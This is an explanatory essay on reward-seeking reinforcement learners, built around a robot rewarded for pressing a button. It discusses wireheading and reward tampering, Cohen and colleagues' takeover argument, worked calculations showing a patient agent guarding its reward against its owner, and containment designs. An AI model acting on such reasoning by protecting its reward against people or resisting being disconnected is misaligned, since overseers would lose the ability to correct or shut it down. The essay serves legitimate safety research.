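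*Physics of RL* studies a fuller version of this competition. In its model, some of a learner's attempts involve reasoning about reward and the rest don't. Each approach has its own level of skill, and whichever earns more reward becomes more common and so gets more practice. Reward-seeking can become dominant by starting out better or by improving faster. In simulations with many environments, this became more likely as variety increased, provided that reward-seeking was more skilled on average and transferred to new environments at least as well as the separate habits did. With varied enough training, even a learner that rarely reasoned about reward at first could end up doing so most of the time.

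The conclusion depends heavily on those provisos, and the essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that reasoning about reward and ordinary skill are separate, so improving one does not improve the other. Readers pointed out that reward-seeking might depend on ordinary skill in every environment, since a robot that knows what the owner will pay for still has to be able to solder. In that case, the extra reasoning might not help enough to justify it. Arithmetic is also useful in many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training could favour general competence instead.

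If varied training does favour reward-seeking, a robot trained only to press a button is unlikely to develop it. The robot has one task, one rewarded action and a grader that never makes a mistake, so a habit of pressing earns as much reward as an understanding of reward could. A robot that wants its button and can make plans about it would more likely come from long and varied training on other tasks.

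## Would a far-sighted agent press and do nothing else?

A far-sighted agent would probably do more than press, because a button that might stop working is worth protecting. The pessimistic prediction that it would only press assumes that pressing alone keeps the reward coming. That assumption is more plausible for a robot with a simple habit than for one that wants its button, makes plans and knows that buttons break.

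### What a guard is worth

Suppose the button pays 1 unit per press, but at every step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it breaks for good. A robot that presses for as long as it can collects on average

1 + 0.999γ + (0.999γ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.999γ).

If the robot could remove the risk completely, perhaps with a steel case, it would collect 1/(1 − γ). A perfect guard therefore multiplies the return by

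1 + 0.001γ/(1 − γ).

Building the guard takes time away from pressing, and the button may break before the guard is ready. If the work takes m steps, the plan is worth (0.999γ)^m/(1 − γ), which gives the longest job that is still worth doing:

| Discount factor | Return without a guard | Return with a guard | Guard multiplies the return by | Longest job worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 1.01 | none |
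| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 1.10 | 8 steps |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 346 steps |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 10,000 | 11 | 2,178 steps |

At γ = 0.9, the robot shouldn't give up even one press to protect the button. At γ = 0.9999, it could spend 2,000 steps learning metalwork and still collect more discounted reward than by pressing throughout. The reward per press cancels out, so the choice depends on whether the robot cares about rewards further off than the 1,000 steps the button lasts on average. The calculation is the same whether the danger is a worn spring, a power cut or an owner who might disconnect the wire, so a patient robot has a reason to guard against its owner too.

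Further protection becomes less valuable as the risk falls. Once a robot with γ = 0.9999 has cut the risk to one in a million per step, removing the remaining risk would add only 1 percent to its return.

A learner also has to estimate the risk, and its own experience may mislead it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define an agent's death as the point after which it observes nothing more. They prove that the longer AIXI survives on the course it is following, the closer its estimate of its chance of dying there gets to zero, whatever the true chance is. The same happens to the robot if it estimates the risk of a breakdown as 1/(n + 2) after n steps without one. After 10,000 steps, with γ = 0.9999, a guard seems to double its return, but after a million steps a guard seems to add only 1 percent. A long run of luck could therefore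 make even a patient robot careless, unless it has read about other people's buttons breaking. AIXI may also still expect death from actions it has never tried.

### The case for a takeover

Ring and Orseau took the same reasoning further in the second half of their delusion box paper, where the environment can overwrite the agent's program. The reinforcement-learning agent can still set the box to report full reward at every step, so only losing its program can lower its reward. They analysed a simple case in which the only other program is a "simpleton" that sets the reward to zero. In that case, the best policy for collecting reward is the same as the best policy for an agent that aims only to survive.

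Because this agent needs to fake only its reward, it can still see threats coming. The goal-seeking agent can't while faking its observations. Ring and Orseau suggest that before using the box, it might look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The best-known argument that such an agent would be dangerous is *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (*AI Magazine*, 2022). Cohen explains the thought experiment it starts from in the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea). A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

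The box removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people want, but the agent still has two explanations for its reward. The reward might be the number on the box or the number that reaches the computer. These are normally the same, but the agent could test which one determines its reward by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward rises, the agent has learned that it can get reward by controlling what the camera sees, whatever the state of the world.

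Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain terms, they are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its surroundings.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that its reward is a physical signal.
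4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

Turner's objection that a trained agent may not think about reward at all counts against the assumption about hypotheses. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that faces one new video game after another and plays each of them 50 times. It can't do well without working out what earns points in each game. This is a good reply for agents that have to learn new tasks from reward as they go, but it doesn't cover an agent that stops learning when its training ends. Cohen accepts that such an agent could not run the experiment with the card, but he expects few developers to give up continual learning, because it is so useful.

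Cohen concedes that the assumption about bias fails for an agent that has only seen chess positions. For that agent, "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. The workshop robot lacks this protection because it has cameras and can see the wire. Cohen thinks most valuable agents will be like the robot, because the economy is in the real world and developers will build on models that already describe that world.

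How much reward an agent gives up to run a test also depends on the discount factor. A robot that experiments for ten steps without reward loses 65 percent of its return at γ = 0.9 and 0.1 percent at γ = 0.9999. Cohen similarly says that an experiment takes up a larger share of the time a short-sighted agent cares about.

Cohen considers the assumption about rational learning the most likely to fail. He gives a 40 percent chance that it doesn't hold for at least 40 percent of extremely advanced agents, an estimate he deliberately skews towards optimism. Agents that closely imitate people might be an exception, but he expects imitation to become much less useful once agents outperform people in general.

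The last two assumptions concern the agent's abilities. A robot bolted to its bench could meet all the others and still only press the button, because it can't reach anything that would help protect it. Cohen limits his conclusion to agents capable of taking over the world and makes no claim about a machine only as intelligent as Einstein.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that if all six assumptions hold, humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner. The agent can always use more energy to make its future reward slightly more certain. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy until they had none left to grow food.

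That final step needs the most care because the last gains in safety are so small. If the robot has to stop pressing to protect the button, removing a one-in-a-million risk at γ = 0.9999 justifies at most 98 steps of work. But if other machines can do the work while the robot keeps pressing, it loses no reward by adding protection, so even a tiny gain is a reason to continue. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is much more plausible for an agent that can delegate the work in this way.

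The form the protection would take is also hard to predict. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes expects an agent that wants button presses to try to stop people interfering with them, but he is unsure what else it would do. The agent might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons and connect them all to itself.

### The case for a machine that stops

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made the opposite prediction in a tongue-in-cheek tweet. He called it the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with "a task that is harder than hacking its reward function", according to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. Bach was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

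Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. Once Lem's machines are clever enough, they compare doing a task with getting out of it and choose whichever is easier. Some play stupid so people will leave them in peace.

A later essay, *The Lebowski Theorem*, sets out the argument sympathetically. A machine rewarded for smiles could feed false pictures to its own cameras or raise the counter that records the smiles, which would be quicker and less risky than turning the solar system into tiny smiling faces. The essay argues that, whatever catastrophe we imagine, the machine could usually get the same reward with less trouble.

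One reader objected that the words "bother" and "harder" seem to assume a machine that avoids effort. A reward maximiser has no reason to avoid effort unless it reduces the reward. The existence of an easy hack is a good reason to expect the machine to abandon its task, and Cohen would agree, but it isn't a reason to expect less effort afterwards, when the only thing left to improve is how long the reward lasts.

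Contributors to the forum LessWrong had already debated a better reason. One of them expected a clever learner to get its button taped down and then stop anyone from removing the tape. Another replied that this was true of tape but not of more thorough hacks. If the machine rewrites its reward so that every action earns the maximum, it has no basis for preferring one action to another, so it can't plan or defend itself. It might also tamper with its clock so that it no longer had a future to protect. The first contributor came to agree and concluded that such machines would be easy to kill.

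The reply is right about the robot after the change, but the robot chooses its plan before the change. Suppose the workshop robot can rewrite its reward to 1 for every action, after which it will be inert, and the owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of noticing and undoing the change. The robot could rewrite its reward at once, or it could first spend 1,000 steps making sure nobody can undo the change, with a 1 in 1,000 risk at each of those steps of losing its chance to rewrite the reward. At γ = 0.9999, rewriting at once is worth 909 units and preparing first is worth about 3,330. At γ = 0.99, rewriting at once is worth 91 units and preparing first is worth less than 0.01.

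A robot that is short-sighted, or that doesn't foresee what will happen to its planning, therefore makes the change straight away and becomes inert. A patient robot with good foresight makes its preparations first, and Cohen worries about those preparations.

In a later discussion, someone asked why a machine that was going to tamper with itself would not alter its own forecasts to predict certain survival. The reply was that the machine would judge this change using its present forecasts, under which believing itself safe brings no extra reward. Others doubted that inert machines would be much of a safeguard, since their builders would presumably switch them off and try another design.

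### Judging by present or future standards

Many researchers reject the Lebowski theorem for a different reason. They argue that an advanced agent would not hack its reward, because it would recognise that a higher counter is not what it wants. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this is true for agents that can replace their own *utility function*, the rule by which an agent scores how well things are going.

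Suppose the robot's utility function gives it an average of 0.5 per step for repairing radios, and the robot could replace it with a function that always gives 1. At γ = 0.99, repairing radios is worth 50. If the robot scores the future with whatever function it will have then, the replacement is worth 100, so it makes the change. If it scores the future with its present function, the replacement is worth nothing because the repairs would stop, so it leaves the function alone.

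*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) showed that an agent of the latter kind has at least one best policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues later proved that all its best policies essentially avoid self-modification, provided the agent also anticipates the effects of its modifications.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it scores the future with the new function, it makes the change and then cares only that nobody changes the function back. If it scores the future with its present function, it leaves the function alone, even though that function only counts reward, because its future self would no longer try to earn any. Their proofs cover only changes to the agent itself.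 An agent that counts reward could still tamper with the signal that delivers it, a problem that Everitt and Hutter treat separately. *The Lebowski Theorem* raises a related question on Bach's behalf: why would an agent care about real victories if its designers explicitly reward the counter?

The two sides are therefore describing different agents. Bach's machine wants a high number, and it would press the button and do nothing else only if it ignored the distant future or destroyed its own ability to plan for it. Cohen's agent wants the signal to stay high at every future step, so it has reason to keep acting as long as anything threatens the signal. An agent that wants working radios has no reason to press the button, although it too might guard the workshop.

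### Designs that rely on a contented agent

Several researchers have tried to produce the quiet outcome deliberately, by limiting either how far ahead an agent looks or how much it has left to gain. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter take the first approach in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI considers only the rewards of the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. Its text can affect the outside world only after those rewards have been given, so power outside the room is of no use to it.

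In the workshop, a 100-step episode has much the same effect as a low discount factor. If the button has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking at each step, pressing it without a guard earns an average of 95.2 units of reward out of a possible 100. Building a guard would lose the agent more reward than it saved if it took more than four steps.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the mentor steps in less and less often. They call it unambitious only "asymptotically", meaning in the long run, once it has learned an accurate model of its surroundings. It is also far from practical, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

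The main objection is that people want agents for projects that last longer than a session in a locked room. In his essay on the six assumptions, Cohen himself expects few developers to choose this set-up unless regulation requires it, because it would be "a bit of an ordeal". An agent that ignores everything after the episode also can't properly value a repair whose benefits come next week.

Bostrom's proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted at length in *Reward button alignment*, reduces what the agent has left to gain. The designers build the agent to value certain secret sequences of numbers, called reward tokens, which they generate in advance and hand over one at a time while it cooperates. The first token brings 99 percent of the agent's maximum utility, the second 99 percent of what remains, and so on, so the agent always cares far more about the next token than about all the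 later ones together.

Bostrom suggests arranging matters so that rebelling carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than a 1 percent risk. These figures are just enough to make cooperating the better choice. Let R be the utility the agent has yet to receive, and suppose that losing the next token ends the supply. The next token is worth 0.99R, so cooperating brings an expected utility of more than 0.99 × 0.99R = 0.9801R from that token alone. Rebelling brings at most 0.98R, even if a successful rebellion would secure every later token.

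Because the margin is so narrow, a little distrust is enough to make the agent rebel. If it thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the operator won't deliver the reward, cooperating is worth at most 0.97R, and a rebellion with a 2 percent risk of failure becomes the better choice. Bostrom himself notes that the operator might change their mind, demand more, become incapacitated or fail to notice that the work is done. He adds that the scheme works only if people can tell whether the agent's results are in their interest. Byrnes's more basic objection is that nobody knows how to install a chosen utility function in a modern AI. He thinks the tokens could still work if trainers taught an agent to want them as it would want a button press.

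In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson make shutdown the reward. The agent's only final goal is to be switched off, and its owner agrees to switch it off once it has finished a task. If it became powerful enough to ignore the owner, it would presumably switch itself off, which would be harmless and would warn people of what it could do.

A small change to their rewards can make the theoretical agents that Martin and colleagues studied seek death. Suppose pressing the button gives −1 and any other action −2, instead of 1 and 0. Pressing still earns 1 more than any other action. But at γ = 0.99 an endless future of pressing is worth −100, while death counts as 0 because no more rewards arrive. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative. A designer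 could easily cause either result by accident, because adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged.

The usual objection to shutdown-seeking is that frightening or manipulating people may be the agent's easiest way to get switched off. Goldstein and Robinson believe they can solve this problem. Their scheme also depends on how long the agent wants to be off. An agent satisfied with being switched off once has nothing to guard, but one that wants to stay off has a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it, much as the robot has a reason to protect its button.

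The most recent of these proposals, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* from 2026, starts from the agents that developers already have. If a model has picked up an unintended but modest want, such as a high score from its grader, developers could satisfy it at the end of every task, unless they caught the model undermining their control. They might also give a small bonus for good work. The essay compares this want to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person as long as people don't have to steal to eat.

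To find out how much payment is enough, developers would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 percent chance of whatever easy-to-provide thing it most wants, with some neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the payment until the model had no preference between the two. A model whose wants are all easy to satisfy should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. That threshold is about 89 percent if the model is 90 percent confident, and about 50 percent if it is only half confident.

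This depends on the model wanting something that a developer can provide within a single task. A developer can easily satisfy a model that wants a high score for today's work, but not one that wants reward for as long as possible. Once that model has full reward today, the only way it can gain more is to make the reward last longer. Redwood Research also considers it hard to satisfy a model that wants to influence which versions of it developers deploy, or one that wants something as a means to long-term power.

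Mixed motives are the most serious problem. If 90 percent of a model's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 percent is a wish for power, satisfying the 90 percent could leave the wish for power driving its behavior, though the model would still not want to lose the rewards it was being given. Developers would therefore need good evidence that nearly all of the model's unwanted motives are easy to satisfy. The essay describes two attempts to use the method on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having any preferences of its own. In one attempt, it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Two conversations can't show whether the denials were accurate.

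Redwood Research also admits that the proposal would eventually fail as AI systems became far more powerful than people. Even before then, a satisfied model might not work as hard. The desire for reward may keep a model working after its program has failed the tests for the tenth time. More training could restore the effort, but it might also teach the model to care more about the bonus, so that the easily provided reward no longer satisfied it.

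## What does an easy task leave an agent unable to do?

An easy task leaves a new learner able to do almost nothing else, because training stops changing the learner once all its attempts earn the same reward. A model that already has other skills is better off. It doesn't need those skills to press the button, but whether they fade depends on how much the training changes the model.

The word "capable" can refer to what an agent's design could learn, what the agent has learned, or what it is currently doing. The workshop robot's learning program could master radio repair, but if the robot has only ever pressed the button, it has learned one movement. Suppose the owner buys a second robot that has spent years in a repair shop and puts it in front of the same button. A visitor would see both robots pressing the button. If the owner then disconnects it and rewards repairs instead, the first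 robot has to learn repair from the beginning, while the second might mend a radio the same day.

The claim that a button hides an agent's capability therefore fits the experienced robot much better than the new one, which has no skills, only a program that could still acquire them.

Today's language models resemble the experienced robot. They learn grammar and arithmetic from enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so a button introduced during reinforcement learning can only leave those skills unused or erode them.

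### Does narrow training wear skills away?

Narrow training sometimes erodes other skills. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, with rewards for reasoning alone. Its performance on a perception task dropped by 7 percent, and it fell behind the original model after about 100 rounds of training. When the researchers mixed general tasks back in and kept adjusting the weight of each, the model ended 2 percent above its starting point. They also tested reasoning models from other developers, and most did worse on perception and robustness than the models they were built from. One exception was MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers rewarded several kinds of skill at once.

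Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found almost no loss of existing abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy supplied answers, produced similar gains on the new task but much more forgetting.

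The best predictor of forgetting was the distance between the trained model and the original, measured by how much their choices differed on the new task. A curve based on this distance accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. Reinforcement learning usually keeps the model closer to the original because it works on the model's own attempts, making some more likely and others less so. A further test in the image experiment checked whether the distance mattered rather than the method. It used supervised training on the set of correct answers closest to the original model's behaviour, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

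*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but suggests that this depends on the starting model. In a simplified mathematical setting, supervised training could forget less when the original policy had a single peak, or one cluster of likely behaviour. Reinforcement learning forgot less when the policy had several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model with many skills.

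These results are compatible with the 7 percent drop. Phan and colleagues tested perception in a vision model and warn that the danger is greatest when training goes on for a long time with nothing to limit how far the model changes. None of these experiments used a reward as trivial as one for pressing a button. The nearest equivalent is a reward for putting an answer in the required format, whether or not the answer is correct. Phan and colleagues cite evaluations in which models trained on such a reward alone could lose even more of their original performance than other reinforcement-trained models.

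If the loss of other abilities depends on how far training moves a model from where it started, a model that already presses the button now and then should lose little by learning to press it every time, while one that has to change a great deal before it presses at all could lose more. In both cases, much of the change should come early, while some attempts still fail.

### When every attempt succeeds

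GRPO, the method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average, shows why the change slows down. It gives each attempt an *advantage*,

A = (r − r̄)/s,

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ the average reward in its group and s the spread of rewards in the group. A negative advantage makes an attempt less likely. If all the rewards are the same, the method sets every advantage to zero.

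Suppose each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that they all succeed or all fail is

p^G + (1 − p)^G,

as Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, notes. For groups of eight this gives:

| Success rate | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% |

The same percentages apply when the learner usually fails, so a task it solves 1 percent of the time also wastes 92 percent of its groups. The robot that had to choose between pressing and attempting repairs was pressing 99 percent of the time by about step 1,000. If its owner had trained it in groups of eight from then on, rewarding only the press, about 8 groups in 100 would have changed it.

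Those 8 groups wouldn't help it to learn repairs either. Most would contain seven presses and one other action. Each press would get an advantage of about 0.38 and the other action about −2.65, so the remaining signal would push the robot to press even more reliably. *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives the average size of the advantages in a group where a fraction p of the attempts succeed:

p × (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

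It equals 1 when half the attempts succeed, 0.66 when seven in eight do, and 0 when all of them do.

Suppose two versions of the robot's policy both press the button every time, but one also has a good understanding of radios. They earn the same reward, so training doesn't select for the version that understands radios. It would select against that version only if understanding radios interfered with pressing.

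Other training methods have a similar weakness. According to *SPEED-RL* (2025), whose analysis covers GRPO, PPO and several other methods, random noise outweighs the useful signal when a model's success rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. This noise could also contribute to erosion, since random changes that don't affect the button press might still damage a skill that isn't rewarded.

Many developers add a penalty for departing from the original model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a small model on 190 mathematics problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished and the penalty dominated, so the training mostly held the model close to its original behaviour. That would give the experienced robot some protection. But developers usually compute the penalty on the current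 task, and Phan and colleagues point out that staying close to the original model on that task doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other knowledge.

Designers can get a signal from a group whose rewards are all equal by adding something else for training to favour. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one method that uses the model's uncertainty about each word, and another that combines this with corrections to the model's errors. Designers could also change the reward itself. If faster presses earned more reward, training would keep selecting faster presses for a while, which would make the robot quicker but no better at repairing radios.

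### Why designers choose tasks of middling difficulty

Designers who want a model to keep improving look for tasks that it solves some of the time. Koyluoglu tested an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model on 37,970 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The model succeeded either every time or not at all on 51.4 percent of the problems, so about half of the computing spent on attempts would not have improved it.

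Training can be wasted on tasks that are too hard as well as tasks that are too easy. *What Broke & Why* describes a run on a task too hard for the model to solve even occasionally. Every attempt in every group failed, and the team let the run continue for 156 steps, although the problem was visible by the fifth. Afterwards they resolved to start at a difficulty where some attempts succeed and others fail, and to raise it as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of problems a model solves every time keeps growing during training. It generates extra attempts and discards the groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail.

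Throwing attempts away wastes computation, so Koyluoglu tried to predict which problems would produce mixed results. The method sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. It keeps a running estimate of how much the rewards in each bin vary, draws mostly from the bins where they vary most, and occasionally returns to the others in case they have become useful. Random selection raised the model's accuracy from 37.5 to 41.6 percent, and this method raised it to 42.9. *DAPO*'s approach needed about twice as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

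Koyluoglu's survey describes two other projects with similar rules. One keeps only the computer tasks that an agent completes one, two or three times in four attempts. The other, R-Zero, trains one model to invent problems for a second model to solve. The inventor gets the most reward when about half of the solver's answers to a problem match the solver's most common answer.

Training only on problems of medium difficulty isn't always best, however. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a model on school mathematics and kept re-estimating how hard each problem was for it. Test accuracy averaged 64.5 percent when the problems stayed at medium difficulty. Moving on to somewhat harder problems raised it to 65.9 percent, but moving on again to a harder band lowered it to 64.1 percent. The differences are small and come from one set of problems, but they suggest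 that the problems with the strongest immediate signal don't always produce the best final model.

Pressing a button can be moderately difficult only for a robot that still misses it. Once the robot presses it reliably, the owner would need harder versions of the task, and a plain button has none. Radio repair ranges in difficulty from replacing a flat battery to finding an intermittent fault that appears only when the radio is warm.

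### What an agent must know to meet many goals

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the link between tasks and knowledge more exact. It concerns an agent that accepts different goals and can achieve many of them. A goal may require the agent to reach some situation immediately, at the next time step or eventually. It can also combine several such requirements in sequence or as alternatives. The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of requirements in its longest sequence. A repair that requires the robot to open the case, replace a part and close the case has a depth of 3.

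The theorem assumes that:

- the world has a finite number of situations, and the agent can get from any of them to any other;
- the agent sees its situation completely and has at least two actions;
- the chance that an action leads to a given result doesn't change over time;
- the agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal;
- for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

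The number δ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best possible robot completes a job 80 percent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 completes it at least 72 percent of the time.

Under these assumptions, someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its world behaves. Suppose that tapping a loose connection restores a radio's sound with probability 0.3, and that the connection soon works loose again. The owner gives a robot the goal of tapping the connection 100 times after committing to either at most k successes or more than k, and the robot's first action shows which it has chosen. A robot that chooses well will commit to "more than k" when k is 29 and to "at most k" when k is 30. From this switch, the owner can infer that the probability is about 0.3 without looking inside the robot.

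Repeating this for other actions and results gives a *world model*, here a table of what each action is likely to lead to. If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a result that happens half the time, the limits are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
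| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, because a guess of 0.5 for a probability can never be wrong by more than 0.5. But the limit falls as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. Even an agent that fails 90 percent of the time must encode a fairly accurate model if that rate holds for goals 1,001 steps deep.

With a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. They show that these goals don't require a world model by constructing such an agent whose choices are optimal whatever the probability of a given outcome, which means its behaviour can't reveal that probability.

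The robot at a bare button is in this position. "Have the button down at the next step" is a one-step goal, and the robot can meet it without knowing what a screwdriver does. Pressing a thousand times in a row is a deep goal in the theorem's sense, but the theorem requires success at a whole family of goals, including choices between alternatives, and a robot that can only press would fail most of them. The result doesn't rule out a world model in a robot that presses, and the experienced robot might still have one from its years in the repair shop.

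*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that learning the best policy for a single goal conveys exactly N log₂ M bits of information about the world, where N is the number of situations and M the number of actions. This assumes that nothing is known beforehand about how the world behaves, and that the reward depends on the situation the agent is in. In a workshop with 100 situations and 4 actions, the policy conveys 200 bits. A full world model would need 39,600 separate probabilities, so the best policy for a single goal leaves most of the workshop undescribed.

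The result doesn't cover rewards that depend on actions, such as a reward for pressing a button that is always within reach. If pressing always gives the most reward, "always press" is the best policy in every possible workshop, so we can't learn anything about this particular workshop from knowing that the policy is best. If the robot first has to find its way to the button, the best policy depends on the workshop's layout, and the robot needs some knowledge of that layout to follow it from every starting point.

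Protecting the button would require more than pressing it. A patient robot that builds a steel case around the button has to find metal, cut it and fix it in place. Succeeding at this one plan doesn't satisfy the theorem, but a robot that could deal with many different threats to its button would come closer.

The theorem's weakest point is its assumption that the agent is competent at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its present situation and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper shows that success at goals that test a particular action still implies knowledge of that action's results. An agent may therefore understand soldering very well and know nothing about the fuse box. Richens and colleagues had already tested agents that failed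 completely at some goals, in a simulated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. The world models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Later proofs relax other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, provided that δ is below 0.5. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. Under that assumption, different families of tasks call for different internal structure, such as memory when the agent can't see everything. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that no goal tests.

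These theorems show that an agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also don't explain what would make an agent pursue goals of its own.

### Does agency come with intelligence?

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that even a very intelligent system won't develop the abilities that make up agency unless training selects for them. He lists six, each of which comes in degrees: understanding that it is part of the world, considering long plans, choosing among plans by their outcomes, caring about distant effects, working consistently towards one plan, and adapting when circumstances change.

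One of Ngo's reasons is that our own history may mislead us. Evolution favoured ancestors who used their understanding to improve their situation, so understanding the world and acting on it seem inseparable to us. A system that learned only to answer questions could become extremely knowledgeable without aiming to change anything. Ngo compares it to the human visual system, which does difficult and useful work but has hardly any goals.

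A button selects for almost none of the abilities on Ngo's list. The robot doesn't have to plan or adapt while the button stays where it is. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan, Ngo makes the related point that a system can handle narrow tasks by memorising rules of thumb. Long tasks, varied surroundings and scarce data require something more general. If the owner hid the button in a different place every morning, the robot would have to learn to search.

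Ngo also gives reasons why general intelligence might come with agency. The most practical way to produce general intelligence may be to train systems in complex worlds where planning ahead pays off, and those worlds would also select for agency. Competition between agents would add to the pressure, and so would demand from customers, who will often find an agent more useful than a system that only answers questions. But these arguments all rely on selection, and none applies to a robot alone with a button.

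A reader of the essay raised a harder objection, that abilities can appear without any training for them. Humans launched rockets, for example, though nobody trained them to. Richens and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Their proof requires the agent to succeed at only a small set of simple goals, but the world model those goals require could in principle support any other well-defined goal in the same world. A modest set of tasks might therefore produce abilities that nobody directly selected for.

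The objection shows that an agent can learn things it isn't directly rewarded for. But it gives much less reason to expect this of the robot, because such side effects have to come from abilities the rewarded task uses. People reached space with planning, language and toolmaking, which had helped their ancestors long before anyone built a rocket.

To press a button, a robot that starts from nothing has to learn to recognise it through its cameras and steer a hand to it. Both skills would also be useful at a workbench. But the robot's hand only needs to be accurate enough to hit the button, and holding a soldering iron steady takes much more precision.

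## Which tasks and surroundings have produced a wide range of behaviour?

The agents with the widest range of behaviour have come from varied tasks in which no single easy action earned most of the reward. Some researchers argue that one simple reward is enough to produce nearly every ability we associate with intelligence. Their argument depends on what the agent's surroundings require of it, so a robot that only presses a button does not necessarily disprove it.

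### A reward for round pebbles

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) imagine an agent that receives one unit of reward for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to find its way to beaches, learn how tides move stones, persuade people to help and even set up a company. Nobody would have to reward these skills separately. Similarly, a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals about where they are.

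The argument covers only the abilities that an agent repeatedly needs in its surroundings. A robot with the button within reach needs only one movement to maximise its reward, so it should learn only that movement. The button scenario is therefore consistent with the hypothesis.

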